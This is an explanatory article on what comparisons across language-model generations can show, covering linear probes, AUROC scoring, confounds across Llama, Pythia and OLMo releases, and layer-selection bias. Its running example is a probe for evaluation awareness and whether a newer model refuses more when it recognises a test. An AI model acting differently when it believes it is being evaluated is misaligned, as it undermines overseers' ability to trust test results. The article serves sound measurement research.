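# What comparisons across model generations can and cannot establish about representation and behaviour

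## What is being compared when researchers compare model generations?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers replace their models often, and each replacement is a new generation, as Meta's Llama 3 was after Llama 2. Researchers compare generations to learn what changed inside the models and in their output. They don't have to train any models to do this, but the results are hard to interpret because developers change many things between releases.

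In a hypothetical study, a researcher runs 400 prompts, half from tests of language models and half from ordinary users, through an older model and its successor, and records each network's internal activations. A simple classifier using the older model's activations ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one 70% of the time. With the newer model's activations, it does so 85% of the time. The older model refuses 40% of the harmful requests in the tests, and the newer one refuses 60%. What the researcher can conclude from these results depends on how she got each number and on what else differs between the two models. The results may not show that the newer model is better at recognising tests, a property researchers call evaluation awareness, or that it refuses more for that reason.

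### From random weights to an assistant

A network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, start with random values. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a huge body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token, so the error is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens.

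Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training makes it follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict tokens, but in example conversations with good answers. Preference training, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

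*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence from end to end. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then used "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, training on 50 or 100 billion more to make the models handle long documents, and finally SFT, DPO and RL. It also published the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can run and inspect these just as they can the finished model.

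### Activations and probes

Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own result to what the layer below handed on. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the activations. Weights stay the same once training ends, whereas activations depend on the prompt. Pythia, a suite of open research models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for this kind of study, shows how much the dimensions vary: the smallest model has 6 layers and 512 numbers per token, the largest 36 layers and 5,120 numbers. To compare layers across such models, researchers use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, so that layer 3 of 6 and layer 18 of 36 both lie at 0.5. (Whether the two do comparable work there is another matter.)

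A representation is a pattern in these activations that carries information about some property, such as whether a prompt comes from a test. Nobody can see that pattern by looking at 5,120 numbers, so researchers use a simple classifier called a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A trained model $f$ turns an input $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and the probe $g$ maps those activations to the property. The researcher trains $g$ without changing the model's weights.

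The simplest way to build a linear probe is by difference of means. The researcher averages the activations over a set of test prompts, does the same for a set of ordinary prompts, and subtracts:

$$v_\ell = \bar a_\ell^{\text{test}} - \bar a_\ell^{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}, \qquad s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)\cdot \hat v_\ell .$$

Here $\hat v_\ell$ is a direction of length 1 at layer $\ell$, and $s_\ell(x)$ is the probe's score for a new prompt $x$. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (5, 6) for test prompts and (2, 2) for ordinary ones. The difference is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the direction is (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and one with activations (1, 2) scores 2.2, so the probe ranks the first prompt as more test-like.

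Researchers choose which prompts go into the two averages. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, use pairs that share a question, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and differ only in the answer, "(A) Yes" or "(B) No". They read the activations at the answer in each of the 80 layers of a Llama model, which gives 80 directions from one set of pairs. To score a new prompt, they average the projection over all its tokens. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They read only the last token, and they subtract in the opposite order, so a high score means an ordinary prompt. Both teams built a difference-of-means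 probe for evaluation awareness, but the two methods are not guaranteed to find the same direction.

Logistic regression fits the direction to the labels instead. It looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$p(\text{test}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a_\ell(x)+b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for test prompts and close to 0 for ordinary ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) follows a common recipe: rescale every coordinate of the activations to the same spread, then fit $w$ with a penalty on large values. The penalty matters because activations have so many coordinates. With 5,120 numbers per prompt and a few hundred prompts, some $w$ will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if somebody has assigned the labels at random. That is also why a probe's score only counts on prompts that played no part in building it. Difference of means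 has much less freedom to fit accidents, since it simply takes the line between two averages. The price is that it can do poorly where many coordinates vary together, a situation that logistic regression can correct for.

### Scoring the probe

The standard score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easiest to understand as a count of pairs. Here are five prompts with made-up probe scores from two models.

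| Prompt | Kind | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | test | 0.9 | 31 |
| B | test | 0.6 | 24 |
| C | test | 0.4 | 12 |
| D | ordinary | 0.7 | 18 |
| E | ordinary | 0.2 | 5 |

Three test prompts (A, B and C) and two ordinary ones (D and E) make six pairs of one test prompt and one ordinary prompt. In the older model, A outscores both D and E, while B and C outscore only E. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. In the newer model, B also outscores D, which raises the AUROC to five out of six, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe separates the prompts with its sign reversed.

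AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the newer model's much larger scores don't affect the result. This helps when comparing models, because activations in different models have different typical sizes. Five prompts are enough to illustrate the calculation but too few to support conclusions, because swapping one pair changed the AUROC by 0.17. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, uses 200 prompts of each kind, which makes 40,000 pairs, though these come from only 400 prompts.

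### Behaviour as a rate

In a comparison between models, behaviour has to mean the rate of some output under fixed conditions, not a single output such as one refusal. These conditions include the prompts, the instructions around them, the randomness of the sampling (the "temperature"), the number of attempts and the rule for deciding what counts. Heidari and colleagues generate three outputs for each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1, and a second language model grades each output from 0 to 3 by how clearly it shows awareness of a test. The behaviour is then the share of the 3,000 outputs at each grade. Manek asks the model directly whether an item comes from an evaluation or from deployment, takes the most probable token at every step, and searches the reply for keywords, excluding replies that contain none. Both procedures concern evaluation awareness, but a model could easily score high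 on one and low on the other.

Researchers cannot always test every model generation under the same conditions. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) ran successive Claude and GPT models 100 times each, using a temperature of 0.7 for models that let the user set it and the default for the rest.

The invented refusal rates are also incomplete, because they cover only the tests. If the newer model also refuses 60% of the same requests from ordinary users, and the older one 40%, then the newer model is more cautious in both settings, not just in tests. To show that a model treats tests specially, researchers need to compare its refusal rate in tests with its rate for ordinary users. They can then check whether the difference between those rates has grown from one generation to the next.

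### Four units of comparison

"Comparing models" covers at least four kinds of comparison, and they hold very different things fixed.

Comparisons between separate releases are the least controlled. The researcher can hold the prompts and the measurement constant, but little about the models except their developer. Even model size can be matched only roughly. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) compares generations of the Qwen and Gemma models at similar sizes, but has to pair a 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model with a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, and a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model with a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model. Data, architecture and post-training can also differ. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) matches successive releases task by task, but says the result does not isolate the causal effect of training.

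Models of different sizes within one release usually share an architecture and much of their training data. Pythia is unusually well controlled, with eight sizes trained on the same data in the same order and with the same batch size. Even so, the number of layers, their width and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) change with size, and not always smoothly. The Pythia model with 410 million weights has 24 layers, while the one with 1 billion has 16. In commercial releases, post-training can also differ between sizes. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones at that stage. Comparing sizes within a release does not directly show how generations differ, but it can show how much of a difference between generations size might explain.

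Some releases share a base model. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, both descend from the same base weights at a given size. They therefore share pretraining data, architecture and size, and any difference between them arose in post-training. Many developers also release the intermediate stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the order in which such models were trained, for instance from the OLMo 2 base model with 7 billion weights to its SFT version, then DPO, then the final Instruct model. It helps to check which base model a release descends from, because there may be more than one. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the developers of InternLM2 released two base models, and that the SFT version descends from the one with less pretraining. A researcher who compared the SFT version with the other base model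 would attribute the effect of extra pretraining to SFT.

Comparing checkpoints from one training run holds the most fixed. Architecture, size and seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices) stay the same, while the amount of training and the data used change. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every model is best understood as a snapshot of a process. But a run is uniform only within a stage. *How2Everything* (2026) scored an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights on step-by-step instructions and got 1.59 at the last pretraining checkpoint and 6.39 after midtraining. The increase coincided with a change of data as well as more training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a property appears in one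 model, but not why Llama 3 differs from Llama 2.

### Four claims

Researchers could make four claims from the invented case, in which the AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.85 and the refusal rates are 40% and 60%. An argument from a model's internals to its behaviour needs more evidence for each claim than for the one before.

The first claim is that the representation changed. To support it, the researcher needs activations from both models on the same unseen prompts, probes trained in the same way, and enough prompts that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, the claim concerns only decodability, which is how well a probe recovers the property. Belinkov points out that a probe can score well even if the model doesn't use the information.

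To claim that behaviour also changed, a researcher needs outputs from both models under the same conditions. Anyone with access to those outputs can test this claim on its own, without a probe. It is a second step only for researchers who want to connect behaviour with the models' internal representations.

Comparing two models is not enough to show that a representation and a behaviour change together. It gives only one change in each, and if each were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the other, they would go the same way half the time. Testing the claim takes more models or checkpoints, including some in which the representation hardly changed, to see whether the behaviour hardly changed there too. Heidari and colleagues look for a relationship within a single model by comparing probe score and grade prompt by prompt. This can give a different answer, because both averages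 could rise from one generation to the next even though the prompts with the highest probe scores are not the ones that the model refuses. Even if all these measures do change together, differences in training may explain it. For example, the newer pretraining data might contain more writing about AI tests, while a separate round of safety training made refusals more common.

Only an intervention can settle whether one caused the other. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations, $a_\ell \to a_\ell + \alpha\, c_\ell$, and looks for a change in the output. In ablation, she disables a component. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes certain attention heads in Pythia, which are components that carry information from one token to another. These heads began to link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as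 "marinated", at about the same point in training at which the model began to tell the meanings apart. Trott notes that this timing did not show that the heads were responsible. To test that, he and a colleague disabled them at every checkpoint and compared the loss of performance with the loss from disabling random heads.

If steering the newer model towards "test" produced more refusals, the researcher would know that this direction can cause refusals in that model. To find out whether the stronger representation raised the refusal rate from 40% to 60% between generations, she would also have to weaken it in the newer model to roughly the older model's level, leave the rest of the model intact, and see whether the rate fell back.

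## What changes between one release and the next, and which lineages hold something fixed?

The researcher in the invented case knew little more than that one model succeeded the other. For real models, she could use technical reports and model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, to find out part of what changed. These documents show how much can change from one generation to the next, and help her find comparisons in which less changes.

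### Llama, from 1 to 4

Meta has documented its Llama models in very uneven detail. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the first generation, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers Llama 3.1, and Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, covers Llama 3.3. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is an independent synthesis of what Meta has made public about Llama 4.

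In the table, T stands for trillion and 7B for a model with 7 billion weights. Context is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several attention heads share part of their stored data, which saves memory.

| Release | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining data | Tokeniser and architecture | Post-training |
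|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 1.0T (7B, 13B); 1.4T (33B, 65B) | Seven public sources, with shares | Vocabulary of 32,000; dense; context 2,000 | None: base models only |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2.0T | New public mix; shares not disclosed | Same tokeniser; dense; GQA in 34B and 70B only; context 4,000 | SFT, then RL from human feedback |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | About 15T | Shares by type of text; full list of sources not disclosed | Vocabulary of 128,000; dense; GQA in all sizes; context 128,000 | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO |
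| Llama 3.3 (December 2024) | Over 15T | "New mix"; contents not disclosed | 70B only; GQA; context 128,000 | SFT, then RL from human feedback |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | About 40T (Scout); about 22T (Maverick) | Public, licensed and Meta's own data; shares not disclosed | Mixture of experts; text and images; context 10 million (Scout), 1 million (Maverick) | Light SFT, RL, light DPO |

Meta disclosed less about its training data for Llama 2 than for Llama 1. For Llama 1, it listed every source. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied 67% of the training text, and C4, a filtered set drawn from the same archive, supplied 15%. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, and the rest came from scientific papers and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For Llama 2, Meta cleaned the data more thoroughly and drew more heavily on the most factual sources, but it gave no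 shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the proportion of code or books rose or fell.

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 the data changed in amount, content and even unit of measurement. About half of the new tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta also enlarged the tokeniser's vocabulary, the fixed list of pieces into which it can split a text. On a sample of English, the average token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. If that held for all the training text, 2 trillion Llama 2 tokens would amount to 6.3 trillion characters and 15 trillion Llama 3.1 tokens to 59 trillion. The text would then have grown by a factor of 9.3, the token count by only 7.5. (The starting point is itself uncertain, since the Llama 3 report puts Llama 2 at 1.8 trillion tokens, not 2 trillion.)

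A new tokeniser also complicates probing. At those averages, an English prompt of 4,000 characters takes about 1,260 tokens in Llama 2 and 1,015 in Llama 3.1. A probe that averages over tokens therefore averages over different pieces of text in the two models. A probe that uses only the last token may be using a whole word in one model and part of a word in the other.

The same model name can also refer to different releases. Meta released Llama 3 in 8B and 70B versions in April 2024, intending them for use in English. Three months later it released Llama 3.1, which added other languages and a longer context. The Llama 3 report gives results only for Llama 3.1 but calls it "Llama 3" throughout. A study of "Llama 3 8B" could therefore concern either release, so readers need to know which one it used.

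Meta then released smaller models as Llama 3.2. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), which adapted the 1B model to predict defects in 3D printing, Meta pretrained that model using logits from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. In this technique, called distillation, a small model learns from the larger models' scores as well as from the token that came next in the text. This makes Llama 3.2 1B a poor choice for studying the effect of size. If it represented a property much as the 8B model does, the reason might be that both learnt it from text, or that the 1B model learnt to reproduce the 8B model's output.

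With Llama 4, "the same size" no longer has a clear meaning. In Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, each token goes through one expert shared by all tokens and one of 128 others, so the model uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights on any given token. Scout uses 17 billion of 109 billion. A researcher looking for a Llama 3.1 model of equal size could match either the total or the number used per token, and would end up with very different models. Scout and Maverick aren't a controlled pair either, because Meta trained Scout on nearly twice as many tokens and distilled Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training.

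Post-training also changed, which may affect behaviour such as refusals more than any change in pretraining. Llama 1 has no official chat version to compare with Llama 2-Chat. For Llama 3.1, Meta used DPO and rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and is then trained on the best. For Llama 4, Meta relied mostly on RL with harder prompts and kept SFT light, because heavy SFT had limited how much the model explored during RL.

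The generations are also not fully separate. To select web pages for Llama 3.1, Meta had Llama 2's chat model judge a sample of documents, then trained classifiers on those judgements. Llama 2 therefore influenced what Llama 3.1 was trained on, even though the two models use different tokenisers.

Models from different developers can have the same specification but achieve it differently. Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2 both offer a context of 128,000 tokens. But *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) points out that Meta trained Llama 3.1 at that length, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen2 7B and 72B at 32,000 tokens and extended the range with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model encodes positions. If a probe did worse on very long prompts in Qwen2 than in Llama 3.1, this difference would be one of the first explanations to check.

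### One difference, several possible causes

The smallest step in the table is from Llama 1 7B to Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the score rose from 35.1 to 45.3. Benchmark scores are convenient here because Meta published them for both generations, but the same reasoning applies to a probe's AUROC or a refusal rate.

Meta changed at least four things between these two models. It doubled the training tokens, altered the data mix, cleaned the data more thoroughly and doubled the context. It kept the tokeniser, the batch size and the peak learning rate, and at this size it kept the attention mechanism as well. If $e$ stands for the effect of each change, then

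$$10.2 = e_{\text{tokens}} + e_{\text{mix}} + e_{\text{cleaning}} + e_{\text{context}} + \text{interactions}.$$

One equation can't determine four unknowns, let alone their interactions. The extra tokens might have added 10 points and everything else almost nothing. The tokens and the mix might have added 5 each, or the tokens might have added 13 while the longer context lowered the score by 3. This is an identification problem, because all these explanations predict the same observation. More test questions wouldn't help, since they would only measure the 10.2 more precisely.

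Separating the effects requires training models with other combinations of the changes. If each factor can take its old or its new value, there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and Meta released two. Five well-chosen models would be enough if the effects added up, but often they don't. During the development of Llama 3, Meta added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of an 8B model's training, and its scores on separate problems from those benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4%. The same treatment did almost nothing for the 405B model. Because the effect of the data depended on the size of the model, no single number can represent it in the equation.

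Llama 2's other sizes seem to offer a way out, since the number of tokens did not grow equally for all of them.

| Pair (Llama 1 → Llama 2) | Training tokens | GQA introduced | MMLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B → 7B | 1.0T → 2.0T | No | 35.1 → 45.3 | 10.2 |
| 13B → 13B | 1.0T → 2.0T | No | 46.9 → 54.8 | 7.9 |
| 33B → 34B | 1.4T → 2.0T | Yes | 57.8 → 62.6 | 4.8 |
| 65B → 70B | 1.4T → 2.0T | Yes | 63.4 → 68.9 | 5.5 |

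The models whose training tokens doubled gained the most, but they are also the smaller models, had more room to improve, and kept the old attention mechanism. These possible causes vary together across the pairs, so comparing four pairs instead of one doesn't show which of them explains the larger gains.

What the researcher holds fixed can reverse the result. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use a common estimate of training compute, which is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. This gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²², operations for Llama 2 7B and almost the same, 7.8 × 10²², for Llama 1 13B. Touvron and colleagues report eight groups of benchmarks for both generations. Llama 2 7B does better than Llama 1 7B, the model of equal size, on all eight. Compared with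 Llama 1 13B, which used roughly equal compute, it does better only on mathematics (14.6 against 10.9) and worse on the other seven, including MMLU (45.3 against 46.9). The first comparison measures what a user gets from a 7B model and the second what Meta got for its computation, but neither isolates the effect of the new data mix.

Estimating the effect of compute from other models and subtracting it is difficult. Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family of models trained to one recipe. Across 21 families, however, they found large differences in how much capability models gained from a given amount of compute. A new generation can change this relationship as well as the amount of compute, so the older generation's trend is a doubtful guide to the newer one.

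Experiments that change a single factor give a rough idea of how much that factor matters. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collects several from other teams, all measured by the error in predicting the next token. Doubling the training tokens of models with 400 million weights reduced the error by about 4%. Training on a different kind of data changed it by about 10%, and using different data mixtures changed it by up to 6%. These figures can't be carried over to Llama and MMLU, but they give no reason to treat the token count as the main cause and the data mix as minor.

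Developers can isolate the effects of individual changes more easily than outsiders because they can train the missing combinations. Touvron and colleagues tested the longer context and GQA in separate experiments. The Llama 3 team attributes that model's gains mainly to better data and larger scale, and hardly at all to architecture. This is informed evidence about benchmark scores, but it doesn't explain why a probe for evaluation awareness works better in the newer model, since nobody ran those experiments with the probe.

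### Which comparisons hold more fixed?

A researcher who can't train models can look for pairs of existing models that differ in fewer ways. The most closely matched are neighbouring checkpoints from one stage of a training run, followed by models that share a base, then models of equal size trained on two versions of one dataset (such pairs are rare), and finally models of different sizes trained with the same recipe.

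Size can be hard to isolate even within one release. Meta trained the two larger Llama 1 models on 40% more tokens than the two smaller ones, and at half the peak learning rate. If a property were easier to read from the 65B model than from the 7B one, the cause could be size, longer training or the lower learning rate.

If Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct shared a base model, they would be a useful pair to compare, because any difference between them would come from post-training. An FAQ by Curiosity states that they do share one. Meta's card for Llama 3.3 is consistent with this claim, since it lists the same size, context length and December 2023 data cutoff as Llama 3.1, and a similar number of training tokens. It is also consistent with a second pretraining run on similar data. The card describes the data as "a new mix of publicly available online data", but Meta had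 already used that phrase for Llama 2, so it doesn't show whether Llama 3.3 was pretrained separately.

No one can compare the two base models directly either. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how open different models are, lists no published page for a 3.3 base in its *Llama 3.3* entry. Meta did publish the base weights of Llama 3.1 70B, which makes an indirect check possible. Pretraining runs that start from different random values normally end with very different weights when compared number by number, whereas post-training usually changes the weights only slightly. If the weights of Llama 3.3 Instruct are close to those of the 3.1 base, the two models almost certainly share an ancestor, though Meta could still have added some pretraining in between. Without such a check, a study that uses this pair should state that the shared base is an assumption.

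### Pythia

Pythia avoids Llama 1's problem with tokens because its models all trained on the same text, whatever their size. The text was about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a curated collection of mostly English data. Biderman and colleagues also published a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of every training batch, so a researcher who sees a representation appear between two checkpoints can look up everything the model trained on in between.

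The models' names give a distorted idea of their relative sizes. Only about 19 million of the smallest model's 70 million weights are in its layers, and the rest convert between tokens and vectors. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by name, but about 600 times by the number of weights in the layers. Biderman and colleagues recommend counting only the weights in the layers for most analyses, and a graph of decodability against size can look quite different depending on the count used.

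Biderman and colleagues also trained a second set of the suite's eight models on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Comparing the two sets nearly isolates the effect of removing duplicates, since architecture and number of training steps match. However, the smaller copy holds only 207 billion tokens, so the second set was trained on it for about one and a half passes to reach 300 billion. A difference between the two sets at the end of training might therefore come from removing duplicates or from repeating the remaining documents. Earlier checkpoints can help separate these explanations. The second pass begins at about step 99,000 of 143,000, so a difference already present before then can't come from the repetition.

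As Choshen and colleagues mention, a checkpoint from halfway through a long run generally differs from a model whose developers had planned to stop there, partly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A Pythia checkpoint at 150 billion tokens, the midpoint of its run, therefore does not show what a finished model trained on half the data would look like.

Even in a suite built for research, a name may not identify one set of weights. Choshen and colleagues report that Pythia 6.9B exists in two versions, because its developers found inconsistencies in their code and trained it again. The two versions differ in prediction error by 40%, about ten times the difference that chance alone usually makes between repeated runs. Researchers who took their small models from one version and their 6.9B model from the other could mistake the effect of a bug fix for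 an effect of size. *The Llama 4 Herd* recommends that researchers name the exact file they used and, ideally, its revision, which would guard against this.

Pythia's main drawback is its age. Its largest model has 12 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The suite contains only base models, with no official chat versions. It suits questions about how a representation forms in pretraining much better than questions about refusals or about recognising modern AI tests, most of which didn't exist when its developers collected the training data.

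### OLMo, and the difference between open weights and open data

The OLMo models fill much of this gap. Olmo 3 has up to 32 billion weights and was trained on nearly 20 times as many tokens as Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI releases the SFT, DPO and RL stages separately. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) shows the range of comparisons this allows. Liu, Lun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and 32B as well as the 7B Instruct and Think models. They chose Olmo 3 because so many of its checkpoints are available, and added Apertus-8B, which also has public checkpoints, to test whether the method worked outside the Olmo lineage.

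Because the data and code for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are public, a researcher can list nearly everything that changed between the two generations. But a difference between the finished models still has as many possible causes as a difference between two Llama generations. OLMo's advantage for this kind of work is in comparisons within each generation.

Llama is an open-weight lineage, so anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the models, run them and read their activations. This access is enough to train a probe or steer a model, but not to find out what data the model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index lists Llama 3.3's pretraining and post-training data as not disclosed anywhere. The phrase "publicly available" means that Meta found the text in public sources, not that it published the collection. For Llama 4, Meta also used material that outsiders could not assemble,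 including people's interactions with its own assistant.

In the invented case, extra documents about AI tests in the newer pretraining data could explain the better probe score. With Pythia or OLMo, the researcher could count how many of these documents the model had been trained on by each checkpoint, and check whether the training data also included the test prompts. With Llama, she could only note that the explanation was possible.

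Open data and code also allow outsiders to produce some of the missing combinations without paying for a whole training run. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from late checkpoints of Pythia models, using the same text with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. The original and retrained models share all their training up to the checkpoint, and after it their training text differs only in the pronouns.

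## Does a higher probe score in a newer model mean that it represents the property better?

In the invented case, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.70 in the older model to 0.85 in the newer one. A clearer representation of tests could produce that rise, but so could other differences. Extra layers give the researcher more chances to find a high score, extra coordinates give the probe more freedom to fit the data, and the probe may be able to sort the prompts by their wording alone. A score can also stay level while the representation changes.

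### The best of many layers

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the highest score. This produces 16 scores for OLMo 2 1B and 80 for Llama 3.1 70B. If no layer carried information about the property, the scores would scatter around 0.5, but the highest of 80 would still tend to be higher than the highest of 16.

How much this matters depends on how widely the scores scatter. A useless probe puts $m$ test prompts and $n$ ordinary ones in random order. The standard error of its AUROC, which is its typical distance from 0.5, is

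$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}} .$$

With 200 prompts of each kind, as in Manek's study, this gives √(401/480,000), or 0.029. Treating the study's 40,000 pairs as separate observations would give 0.0025, about a twelfth of the correct value.

On average, the highest of 16 independent scores lies 1.77 standard errors above the mean, and the highest of 80 lies 2.43 above it.

| Prompts of each kind | Standard error | Best of 16 useless layers | Best of 80 useless layers |
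|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

These figures are upper limits, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and similar scores, so 80 layers amount to far fewer than 80 independent attempts. Scores also vary less by chance as the probe improves. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error is 0.026 for an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.019 for one of 0.85, by a standard approximation. Choosing the best layer could therefore account for a difference of 0.02 between generations, but not for the 0.15 in the invented case.

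The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report the score on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 open models from seven families. Its probes read facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, at 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models offered no extra choices. The study divided the words into three groups and picked the layer for each group from the results on the other two. The highest score over all layers exceeded the score from this procedure by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and the excess was not consistently larger in deeper models. The separation was incomplete, because the probes used to choose the layer for one group had been trained partly on that group. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter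 method, choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone. The choice may hardly matter if a probe works very well over a range of layers. For three concepts in three models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a layer fixed in advance came within 0.006 AUROC of the best one.

The data the researcher uses to choose the layer matters more. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts written in textbook style and tested them on other styles. Choosing the best layer separately for each model and style gave an average gap between styles of 0.095. Choosing it on textbook text alone gave a gap of 0.160, and a researcher who doesn't know which styles will come up has to choose it this way.

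The choice of layer can also favour one of the two models. In an exploratory report on how Olmo 3 7B represents harmful requests, Maruyama and Pace picked layer 15 because it worked best in the final Instruct model, then used it at all 39 checkpoints they studied. This makes the layers comparable but gives the final model an advantage. Choosing a layer on the newer generation and applying it to the older one would create the same bias. Using the same relative depth in both models doesn't fully solve the problem, since the best depth can shift with model size and differs between architectures. In two small early language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the best layer for reading social bias was often the first or second, and never the last.

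### More coordinates, more freedom

Newer models are often wider, which makes it easier for a probe to fit even random labels. With 480 sentences and 2,048 numbers per token, a perfect fit requires weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w\cdot a_i + b = y_i$ for every sentence $i$, where $a_i$ is the sentence's activation vector and $y_i$ is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. This gives 480 equations in 2,049 unknowns, so a solution exists for any labels as long as no activation vector is an exact linear combination of the others.

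With more sentences, the width matters. Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 sentences by coin toss. A probe on the smallest Pythia model, with 512 numbers per token, would almost certainly fail to separate the two groups, while a probe on the largest, with 5,120, could always separate them. A perfect score on the training sentences is therefore easier to get in a wider model, whatever the model represents.

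Testing on new sentences removes much of this advantage, but not if the training and test sentences share something the probe can memorise, such as individual words. To measure how much a probe memorises, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. It then trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given one random tag wherever it occurred. "Cat" might always get the tag for a past-tense verb. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so the probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

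| Activations and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

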